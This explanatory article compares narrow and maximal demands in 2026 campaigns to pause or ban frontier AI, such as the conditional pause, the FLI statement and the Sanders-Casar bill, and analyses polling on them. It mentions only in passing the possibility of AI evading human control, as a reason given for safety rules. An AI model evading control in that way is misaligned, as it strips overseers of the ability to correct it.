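# Narrow and maximal demands in campaigns to limit AI development: which wins more support

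## What campaigns ask for, and what counts as support

Since 2023 a loose movement of advocacy groups, researchers, trade unions and lawmakers has campaigned to slow, halt or forbid the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its members fear different things, from job losses and new data centres to human extinction, and they disagree about how much to ask for. Some want safety rules that every company must follow, others want a temporary halt, and a few want a ban with no end date. Campaigners against nuclear weapons, landmines and human cloning faced the same choice. Asking for less may attract more people, and more kinds of people, but granting a small demand may change very little.

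Two demands from 2026 show how widely campaigns' requests can differ. Stop the AI Race, a protest group led by former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, marched through San Francisco on 11 July with a single demand, a conditional pause. It wanted the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause work on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) if all the other major developers in the world credibly pause too (Financial Express, 2026, citing the group's website). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

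The promise could affect the companies more than the ban, although it seems the more modest demand. If every company head made the promise and kept it, all training of more capable models would stop, and that training is the core of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. Existing systems would stay in use, according to the Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* (2026). The ban would be permanent, but a company that has not built a superintelligence would not have to switch anything off.

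### Scope and lifting condition

Demands differ in at least two ways: their scope, meaning the activities or systems they cover, and their lifting condition, meaning what must happen before a halt ends. A halt might end when a set date arrives, a system passes a safety test, scientists reach a consensus, or the public consents. A demand is narrow if granting it would change little, either because it covers few activities or because the halt is short or easy to lift. A maximal demand seeks to end an activity altogether and names no date or condition for its return.

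"Narrow" and "maximal" therefore don't form a single scale. A pause on all frontier training is temporary but interrupts companies' everyday business. A permanent ban on superintelligence is maximal in the sense just given, yet it forbids something that, on most definitions, nobody has built. A demand's depth, meaning how much would change if it were met in full, depends on both its scope and the condition for lifting it. Depth is separate from breadth, which is how many people, and how many different groups, back the demand.

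The conditional pause adds a starting condition. Fortune (2026) reported the reasoning that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. A promise that binds only when everyone else is bound removes that risk. One supporter, in *You should come to the AI protest* (2026), read the demand as a call for a "self-ratifying" commitment, which would come into force once the other major labs were on board. A company that made this commitment would give up almost nothing until the last rival joined, and then a great deal. It is much less clear how the pause would end. SFist (2026) remarked before the group's march in March that the organisers had not been explicit about what a pause should accomplish.

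The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, has backed two quite different halts to AI development. In its open letter of March 2023, FLI asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets no time limit. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Chase Hardin of FLI gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

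Irreplaceable, a newer American group, wants an AI freeze until regulations give the public a say in how people use the technology, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* (2026). KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026.

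Mandatory standards involve no general halt. The demands in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles from a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups, include an off-switch for powerful systems and independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. The campaign site Stop the Race to Replace Humans prints the declaration's clauses in *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026).

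| Demand | Scope | Lifting condition | What would stop at once | A proponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | Powerful or highly autonomous systems | None needed: the rules stay, and systems that meet them go ahead | Only systems that fail | The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| Six-month pause | Training of models beyond the best of the day | A date, six months off at the earliest | Training at the leading labs | FLI, in its 2023 letter |
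| Conditional pause | Frontier development at every major lab | Not specified | Nothing until all agree, then all frontier development | Stop the AI Race, up to July 2026 |
| Freeze until public rules exist | AI development, loosely defined | Regulations that give the public a say | New development | Irreplaceable |
| Prohibition until science and the public consent | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Little, on a strict definition | FLI, in its 2025 statement |
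| Permanent ban | Superintelligence | None | Little, on a strict definition | Sanders and Casar |

The last two rows have the same scope and differ only in the lifting condition. How much they differ in practice depends on who judges whether the condition has been met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the FLI statement, said it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A moratorium is an official or agreed halt meant to be temporary; "pause" and "freeze" are campaign words for the same kind of measure. A sceptic could answer that the statement's two conditions, which have no threshold or named judge, might never be met, and that the statement would then work as a ban.

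The freeze raises a similar difficulty about time. In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable aims for binding federal regulations by 1 January 2030. It drew up that timetable before the freeze campaign, as a schedule for winning legislation, and has not presented it as the length of a freeze. But a freeze that began in October 2026 and ended when the rules arrived on schedule would have lasted more than three years, over six times the minimum FLI asked for in 2023.

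The scope of a demand varies just as much, because it depends on definitions. FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026), describes AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. In another summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold, which includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so.

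The word "match" matters a good deal in a "match or exceed" test, because it could extend a ban on a hypothetical machine to a product already on sale. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that on the day in September when Sanders first announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI at roughly human level. If the ban covered such a product, it would be both maximal and deep.

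Campaigns with demands of different scope can set similar conditions for lifting a halt. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed protective legislation. The condition resembles Irreplaceable's, but it applies to data centre construction. Some campaigners make both demands. At the freeze walkouts, the organiser in downtown Denver told Denver7 that he was demanding a freeze on AI, then asked for a statewide moratorium and guardrails on data centres.

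### The groups, and how their demands move

Four more groups recur in the history of these campaigns. PauseAI, a network of volunteers with national branches, wants to pause AI "until it is safe", according to its supporter form. At its London march in February 2026, it made the milder request that the heads of AI companies support a pause in principle, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done, according to PauseAI (2026). StopAI, which is separate from Stop the AI Race, protests outside OpenAI's office against any attempt to build smarter-than-human AI. A StopAI press release of July 2025 advertised one rally with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" ControlAI, a non-profit that started in London, mainly briefs lawmakers and urges them to prohibit superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research centre that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded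 and Nate Soares leads, published a draft international agreement in May 2026 modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* (2026).

Groups move between rows of the table as their demands change. In March 2026 Stop the AI Race asked three company heads only for the conditional promise. By July Trazzi was saying that China would also have to stop. On 17 September, as Africanews reported in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), the organisers wanted a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place, plus a global treaty limiting what advanced AI can do. In November the marchers called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty prohibiting superintelligence. The size of any one march is therefore evidence about support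 for that day's demand and the effect of that week's news, but it is weak evidence about support for the movement's demands in general.

A proposal can also fit two rows. The Sanders-Casar bill combines its permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI development, which would last until a new federal department set safety rules. Someone who backs the bill may want the ban, the pause or both.

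### Five measures of support

Researchers and journalists count at least five different things as "support", though campaigners speak of it as a single quantity. The gap between agreement, which is an opinion, and the other kinds matters most. One of the others is mobilisation, which means that people act for a demand by signing, donating, marching or lobbying.

Agreement is the share of people who tell a pollster that they favour a demand. It is the only one of the five kinds of support that can include people who have never heard of the campaign, and it takes them a few seconds. Much depends on exactly what they agreed to. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in FLI's poll thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. In the same press release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans "don't want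 a race to superintelligence". The 95% appears to be everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development as it stands, so it could include people who want nothing stronger than ordinary regulation.

How much a signature counts as support depends on who signs and on the wording. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request is narrower than any in the table. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who endorsed the letter, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that this restraint allowed people to sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene. Signing may carry some professional risk for an employee. A member of the public who signs through the Stop the Race to Replace Humans site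 gives a name, an e-mail address and a country, and beside the form is a general statement about AI serving humanity. The prohibition on superintelligence is further up the page, among the declaration's clauses, and one cannot tell from the number of signatures how many signers cared about it.

Turnout is the number of people who appear at a march or rally. Marching takes hours and answering a poll takes seconds, so turnout is better evidence of commitment, though weaker evidence that people agree with a particular statement. Sloan, who joined the July march in San Francisco, wrote that he would have stayed away from a protest based on the vague idea that AI is bad. He came because the demand was a real objective that companies could conceivably meet. Others marched for different reasons. Financial Express lists rents, job cuts and environmental harm among the marchers' worries, and Trazzi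 quoted a description of the expected crowd as half AI-safety people and half "random anti-data-center-type groups". The supporter who saw the demand as a self-ratifying commitment acknowledged that taking part did not mean sharing the values of every organisation involved.

Endorsement by organisations, in which a union, charity or campaign group lends its name, is a quick indicator of how broad support is. When PauseAI's British branch marched with another protest group, Pull the Plug, in February 2026, *Scream if you want to move slower!* (Transformer, 2026) noted that movements against AI often divide into safety campaigners worried about extinction and ethics campaigners worried about present harms. A coalition across that divide is worth recording even when the crowd is small. The weakness of this measure is that leaders make the endorsement, and their members may never hear of it.

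Votes by lawmakers are the hardest support to win, and for a demand addressed to governments they are usually what counts in the end. Most of what campaigners report from parliaments falls short of a vote. For instance, *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) credits the group with an open letter signed by 63 British politicians. Counting votes is also biased against demands addressed to companies. Stop the AI Race first addressed its demand to company heads, and no legislature can vote on whether an executive makes a promise. A comparison by votes alone would therefore score its conditional pause at zero for reasons unrelated to its popularity.

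The freeze has more endorsing organisations than the conditional pause, but it drew fewer people in San Francisco. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* (2026) lists 18 partner organisations, among them National Nurses United, Public Citizen, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race itself. The partners include large national bodies with no particular history in AI. Trazzi counted 13 groups behind the July march for the conditional pause. KQED found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 October, the day of the walkout, while newspaper estimates for the July march in the same city ranged from just over 200 to about 400. Part of that gap must be due to the day of the week, since the walkout fell on a Tuesday and the march on a Saturday. Irreplaceable's supporters also rallied across 50 cities and college campuses on the day of the walkout, so the freeze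 may still have drawn more people nationally.

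## The arguments for asking for less and for asking for an end

Campaigners who disagree about how much to ask for often have different kinds of support in mind. Those who would ask for less tend to think of agreement, endorsements and votes, which should be easier to win when a demand requires little sacrifice. Those who would ask for an end to an activity think more about mobilisation, and about what a government or company might concede to relieve the pressure. Both sides argue mainly from how they expect people to behave, and their evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as a failed bill, some book endorsements and a recruitment drive that attracted nobody.

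### What a narrow demand has going for it

A narrow demand gives fewer people a reason to refuse. A parent worried about extinction, an illustrator who has lost commissions and a senator who wants companies to publish their test results could all back independent safety testing. If the organisers add a halt to training, the senator may drop out. If they make the halt permanent, the illustrator may drop out too, since she wanted payment for her work.

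An ally also has to defend the demand to colleagues, donors or voters, which is easier when the demand is small. According to the organisers of PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group there but said she needed more public support before she could act. Similarly, Soares (2025) wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that members of Congress had privately praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, but that none of them would yet endorse it in public. They might have publicly backed a smaller request. PauseAI's leaders argue instead that if enough constituents write in, backing a pause becomes the safe choice for a politician.

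Opponents also find it hard to call a narrow demand extreme. *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) draws a comparison with housing. People who block new homes near their own, often called NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), rarely say they oppose housing. They ask for homes that are affordable, appeal to existing residents and preserve bird habitat, and few people want to argue with any of that. Clare suggested that AI campaigns similarly ask companies not to release unprecedentedly large and surprising models that they cannot prove safe. An executive who opposes this has to defend releasing models that nobody has shown to be safe.

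Clare's readers made two good objections. The first was that if nobody yet knows how to prove such a model safe, his rule is close to a pause, and industry lobbyists will presumably notice. The rule would still restrict companies less than a pause on training, because they could go on building models for their own use. The second objection was that housing is a poor guide, because builders are much weaker than AI companies and town councils don't worry about competition from China. One reader thought genetically modified crops and nuclear power were closer cases, and in those cases the successful campaigners had opposed the technology outright.

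A first win can make a campaign stronger. Volunteers see that their effort produced something, organisers learn which officials return calls, and a new law may create an agency whose staff know the subject. Readers debated this under *AI pause the case for ASAP*. One argued that doing something once generally makes it easier to do again. A sceptic doubted that countries were as prepared for a pandemic after the political fights over Covid lockdowns as they had been in 2020. Someone else replied that lockdowns had made life harder for everybody, whereas a pause in AI research would barely disturb the public. If that is right, a first win helps the next campaign as long as few people come to resent its effects.

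### What a maximal demand has going for it

People volunteer their time for things they think matter. Someone who believes that AI could kill her children may sign a petition for annual safety reports, but she is unlikely to organise her neighbours to campaign for them. A maximal demand may therefore lose most of its possible supporters but keep the ones who do the campaign's work.

A larger demand may even gain a few supporters whom a smaller one puts off. Yudkowsky did not sign FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to solve it.

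A ban is also easy to explain, and supporters can tell whether they have won it, whereas supporters of safety standards may disagree about whether a new reporting rule counts as success. But a clear demand can still be unattractive. A commenter under *What happens after we stop AI* thought "Stop AI" could win only limited support because it offers people nothing more than a future that gets worse more slowly. The commenter contrasted it with "affordability", which promises something voters want.

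Another argument for maximal demands is that they leave room to bargain. Lawmakers seldom grant a demand in full, so a campaigner who opens with the least she would accept will probably end up with less than that. If she opens with a ban, she can settle for a pause. A radical group may also help a moderate one by making the moderate group's request look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Experiments have tested both ideas. Both depend on the other side continuing to negotiate, and several AI safety researchers oppose pause demands because they expect officials to stop listening to anyone who makes them.

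Advocates of large demands also worry about winning too little. *We're Not Ready* imagines a pause based on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on progress in chips and algorithms. It tentatively guesses that such a pause would be bad. One plausible reason is that supporters might think the problem was solved while chips and algorithms kept improving, allowing a larger jump when training resumed. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, argues that if one executive can act overnight without a constituency, another can reverse the action just as quickly. The American nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s also had to keep its supporters after partial concessions.

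Some campaigners would ask for a ban even if they knew that a pause was more popular, because they think they owe people the truth. Yudkowsky ended *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by saying that people who hear of the danger for the first time deserve an honest account of what averting it would take. He thinks it would require nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. When the article was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers share his worries, one commenter objected strongly to a prominent figure asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes. Another noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. His frankness drew attention but also lost him at least some sympathy among likely allies.

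However, campaigners who are honest about the danger still have to decide what to put in a bill. Soares himself says that they can tell a senator exactly what they believe, accept that the senator disagrees, and work with the senator where their interests overlap.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers helps show where the arguments conflict. Suppose that 78 out of 100 people agree with mandatory safety standards, 60 with a pause and 25 with a permanent ban. Suppose also that 1% of those who agree with the standards will act for them, by marching or writing to a representative, compared with 3% for the pause and 8% for the ban. Multiplying the number who agree by the share who act gives the number of activists for each demand.

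| Demand | Agree, out of 100 | Share of those who act | Activists per 100 people | Chance of success | Depth, from 0 to 100 | Chance × depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | 78 | 1% | 0.78 | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Pause | 60 | 3% | 1.8 | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| Permanent ban | 25 | 8% | 2.0 | 2% | 100 | 2 |

The ban has the fewest sympathisers and the most activists. But if only 5% of its sympathisers act, it yields 1.25 activists per 100 people, fewer than the pause. The two demands tie if 7.2% of the ban's sympathisers act. In a poll of 1,000 people, the difference between 8% and 7.2% of the ban's supporters is two respondents, so no ordinary survey could tell which demand had more activists.

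The ban's lead also rests on an assumption about who the activists are. If everyone who would march for a ban would also march for a pause, the pause would draw at least as many marchers, because it would get them and its own milder supporters. For the ban to be ahead by 0.2, at least 0.2 people in every 100 must be willing to act for a ban but not for a pause. Yudkowsky, who declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, was such a person at the time. It is not known how many others there are, and much of the case for stronger commitment depends on that number.

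Activists are only a means to an end, so the right-hand side of the table multiplies each demand's chance of success by its depth. The pause scores highest, and the ban would need a chance of success above 4% to overtake it.

In that product, a refused demand is worth nothing, which anyone who believes in bargaining would dispute. Suppose a government that refuses a ban still adopts other measures, worth 5 points, to calm the campaign. Suppose also that a refused pause brings measures worth 2 points and that refused standards bring none. The ban's total is then 2 + (0.98 × 5), or 6.9. The pause gets 4 + (0.9 × 2), or 5.8, and standards stay at 3. The ban now leads, although its chance of success has not changed. If a refused ban brings only 3 points, its total drops to about 4.9 and the pause leads again.

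The calculation can also include the effect of a first win on the next attempt. Concessions are again left out, and a campaign that has won standards is assumed to go on to seek a pause, which would add 30 points of depth. If its chance of getting the pause is still 10%, the second attempt adds 0.9 (0.3 × 0.1 × 30) and brings the total to 3.9, slightly below the 4 for seeking a pause from the start. If the win has built capacity and doubled that chance, the total is 4.8. If supporters have stopped campaigning and the chance has halved, it is 3.45. On these numbers, starting with standards scores higher only if the first win makes the next one easier.

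Polls can fill in the first column of the table. For the rest, a researcher would need to know how many people take the same action for each demand, and whether the same people act for both. The chance of success also depends on opponents, since a ban may provoke lobbying that a reporting rule would not. The sociologist William Gamson's comparison of American protest groups is one attempt to measure success directly. The hardest things to observe are what officials would have conceded to a different demand and how many supporters stay after a win.

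Critics of a pause differ over whether the problem is its depth, its chances of being adopted, or both. Clare's title allows that a pause might be deep enough but doubts its chances. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), rejects it on both counts, as "bad policy and worse politics". He was writing just after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data centre moratorium, which he expected to crash the AI market. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a detailed reply, objects that people propose a pause precisely because they think milder measures inadequate. This is a fair answer on depth, though it doesn't make a pause any more likely to be adopted. If standards would not prevent a catastrophe, they deserve a depth score nearer 0 than 10, and a good chance of winning them is worth little.

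### Plain speech and the fate of a bill

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about why a demand failed. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which, in Soares's summary, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction much more explicitly and to seek rules with real force. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that this advice had been wrong and that a slightly weaker bill might have survived.

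Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what the bill was for. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology firms. Soares read these as complaints about rules for an ordinary industry. He adds that asking for annual reports makes the warning harder to believe, because people who expected everyone to die would surely ask for more. He concedes that he and his friend each took the veto to confirm what they already thought, so it does not show which of them is right.

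In a comment under the essay, a critic argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack. The critic asked who would have changed sides to support it, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the weaker version surely would not have. Soares named nobody. As he remembered it, he had told the drafters that a franker bill was less likely to pass, but would do more good in public debate and matter more if it did pass, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. In the terms of the worked example, he would give up some chance of success for greater depth and a better result if the bill failed. That choice is coherent, but in making it he concedes that a stricter bill would not have won more votes.

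Soares's more recent evidence comes from endorsements of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which does not soften its message. They asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The security professionals' response is striking, but they were recommending a book, which is easier than backing a ban on what it warns about. Soares's friend found the endorsements surprising but still doubted that the same frankness would have worked in 2023.

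### Whom to persuade

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spends most of his time on relatively cheap precautions that AI companies could adopt. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he recommends this approach mainly for its effect on one's own thinking. Staff at AI companies know the subject and notice bad arguments, while politicians and the public cannot easily correct a campaigner who makes them. He also doesn't need to ally with activists who want the same thing for other reasons. Because his requests are specific, he soon sees whether anyone acts on them, whereas a campaigner for a global ban may wait years to learn whether a sympathetic politician meant it. Shlegeris says that none of this is a strong reason to think moderates have the better overall strategy.

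Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for beliefs that sound reasonable. He cited the 2020 "bio anchors" forecast, which was popular among moderates at the time and gave a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI. Another reader answered that moderate beliefs differ from moderate strategies. This seems right, since someone can expect disaster and still ask for modest precautions. The greater difficulty for Shlegeris's approach is that the best-informed audience may not have the power to decide, since company staff can adopt a new safety test but can't sign a treaty.

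In 2023, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, argued for taking the case to the public. She wanted a global pause on frontier models until it is safe to proceed. Because this sets a condition for lifting the pause, her demand is not maximal as defined here. She drew on the example of the animal welfare movement. The Humane League seeks welfare commitments from food companies and also holds protests, while the more radical Direct Action Everywhere might break into a farm at night to film the animals. Companies are more willing to make commitments when the alternative is worse for them. In the same way, Elmore expected calls for a pause to make milder AI rules look moderate and to shift the burden of proof onto AI companies. She preferred "pause" to "regulate" because people with opposite aims can all call for regulation.

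Her own main worry was partisanship. If Donald Trump took up the phrase "Pause AI", she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. Another contributor to the same debate feared that strong public pressure would lead AI companies to focus on looking good at the expense of doing what was good. This objection seems to apply more to narrow demands than to a pause, because a company can publish an impressive safety report without changing much, but would find it harder to fake a halt to training, provided that somebody checks.

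### One demand for a whole movement

Fournes defends the demand for a pause partly as a way to hold people together. He says a movement needs one clear, concrete and defensible demand. He describes PauseAI's main product as a large body of citizens who understand the catastrophic risks and would help advance many policies besides a pause, such as an international AI agency. He sees drafting proposals that politicians find palatable as mostly a job for other organisations. PauseAI can therefore make a large demand in public while its allies make smaller ones in legislators' offices.

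He also thinks a precise demand protects a movement from capture. He was answering a critic who relayed the worry that inexperienced organisers build up political will and more skilled operators then take it over. For instance, AI companies might set up an industry body, win it a seat on the panel that decides which research may proceed, and use it to stop everybody's research except their own. The critic's precedent was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain the railways and which the railways may later have used to suppress competition.

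A precise demand gives some protection, because supporters can check a politician's offer against it. But the critic had anticipated this answer. If most people in the crowd never cared about the distinction, they may still follow someone who offers a different measure, however often their leaders repeat "a global treaty". PauseAI's own requests also vary a good deal in how far they go. When AI filled the news in September 2026, Fournes proposed that Americans press Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and that Britons press Andy Burnham to convene a summit on one, though a summit would not stop any training.

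A sympathetic reader asked why FLI's superintelligence statement had won far more backing than PauseAI, whose message is similar. Fournes attributed this largely to reach, since FLI spent $17 million in 2024. PauseAI's leaders say their group has operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. He added that some prominent people, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a position in the middle. His explanation is self-interested but plausible, and it suggests that when two demands attract different numbers of signatures, the difference may come from the campaigns' budgets or from who is making the demands.

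### Support won on other grounds

A campaign can broaden its support by welcoming people who want a halt because of jobs, copyright or data centres. Elmore counts this in favour of a pause, which would hold back many harms at once. The objection is that these supporters may never care about extinction, which groups like PauseAI exist to prevent.

One organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI's global body came to accept the objection. The organiser had expected people to join over other harms and take up extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about the animals. But when the Facebook group Artists Against Generative AI, with some 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, the organiser saw no uptake. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser now wants the group to put extinction first in everything it does.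 This is one recruiter's experience, and better material might have drawn more people. But it suggests that artists who agree AI is harmful won't necessarily mobilise for someone else's demand.

Others join for different reasons and stay. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The group responds by keeping extinction at the centre of what it tells politicians and journalists, but the number of members is still a poor measure of how many people fear extinction.

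PauseAI's leaders wrote that people who joined the London march of February 2026 because of present-day harms came to agree on a pause of their own accord at a citizens' assembly afterwards. But one participant recalls that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organising groups had agreed on the pause before the march began.

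These differences would matter a great deal during negotiations, because a government could give many of the marchers what they came for and still let frontier training continue. It could offer to retrain displaced workers, pay artists and let towns veto new data centres nearby. If the government instead granted a binding halt, the differences would matter little, because training would stop whatever the marchers' reasons had been.

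## What polls find when the proposed limit gets stronger

Opinion polls measure agreement, so their results can replace the invented figures in the first column of the worked example. Most Americans say they want AI development to slow down, and most prefer a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation. But when pollsters offer mandatory safety standards as an alternative to the ban, most people choose the standards.

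Almost every poll finds a general wish to slow AI development. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, 64% said "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, and 55% said good and 13% said bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. None of these news and research organisations campaigns for limits on AI.

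The 63% and the 64% can't show whether opinion changed over a summer of alarming AI news, because the two polls differed in how many people gave an opinion. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among the rest, about 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. The polls also don't show which limit people would accept, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a permanent ban or just better labels on chatbots.

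### Standards, a ban or nothing

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American non-profit, surveyed 1,007 likely voters about particular limits on AI. It designed and ran the survey itself and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). AIPI is not neutral about AI. It advocates "a more cautious path", according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

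The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used forced-choice questions, which ask people to pick between two policies instead of rating one alone, though respondents could also say they were not sure. In the wording given in *AI Toplines* (2026), "no regulation" meant that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. This ban is not a maximal demand, because it includes a condition for lifting it.

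In AIPI's polling, voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% and to a ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. If AIPI asked the whole sample all three questions, as it seems to have done, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. AIPI interprets the ban's lead over no regulation more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition.

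Campaigners for a ban can fairly claim majority support as long as the realistic alternative is that Congress does nothing. Their opponents can end that majority by accepting binding rules. By AIPI's figures, the ban would lose about two-thirds of its supporters if standards were offered instead, and companies that had fought regulation for years might come to see standards as worth accepting.

However, AIPI described the standards favorably. It said the guardrails would prevent AI from evading human control, and many people who campaign for a pause doubt that anyone knows how to do this. A voter who took the wording at face value could expect the standards to protect people as well as a ban would, while still allowing new models. More people might have chosen the ban if AIPI had described rules that could fail. On the other hand, the three questions gave no argument against any of the options,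 and a sentence about medical research or competition with China might have increased support for no regulation.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, avoided some of these difficulties by putting several speeds into one question. Adults chose from four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In total, 77% wanted some reduction in pace, and the milder option led by 17 points.

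In the same poll, most people supported safety standards even when the question mentioned a drawback. Quinnipiac asked about making companies meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favor and 9% opposed.

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but very few want to stop it completely. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac found much more support for a stop, at 30%. The most likely explanation is that Quinnipiac's "stop" would end once safety could be evaluated, whereas a complete stop has no obvious end. This suggests that a condition for lifting the halt attracts people who would reject a permanent one, although comparing two separate polls is not a clean test.

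Stronger limits sometimes win more support than weaker ones. AIPI's respondents preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When AIPI asked about single proposals and gave arguments on both sides, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release, while 59% supported the existing arrangement, in which government experts work with companies to test models for national-security risks. The questions differed in other ways, but voters clearly do not just choose the mildest measure. Their support does drop when a limit would stop development altogether.

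### A ban's growing and more partisan support

AIPI had already asked about a ban and no regulation in a January 2025 poll of 1,228 people for the news site Transformer. In that poll, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026 the ban's share had grown by 15 points while the share for no regulation had hardly changed, so the extra supporters seem to have come mainly from people who had been unsure.

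Support for the ban grew much more among Democrats than among Republicans. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share choosing it rose from 47% to 73% among Democrats and from 48% to 56% among Republicans. Some of the change may be due to differences between the samples, since the later poll covered only likely voters. But the new 17-point gap gives some support to Holly Elmore's fear that a pause could become a partisan cause. In October, AP-NORC found a similar division, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast.

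The gap between the parties nearly closed when standards were the alternative. In June 2026, Democrats chose standards over the ban by 64% to 26%, and Republicans did so by 69% to 18%. A campaign that needed votes from both parties would therefore have found it easier to win support for standards than for the ban.

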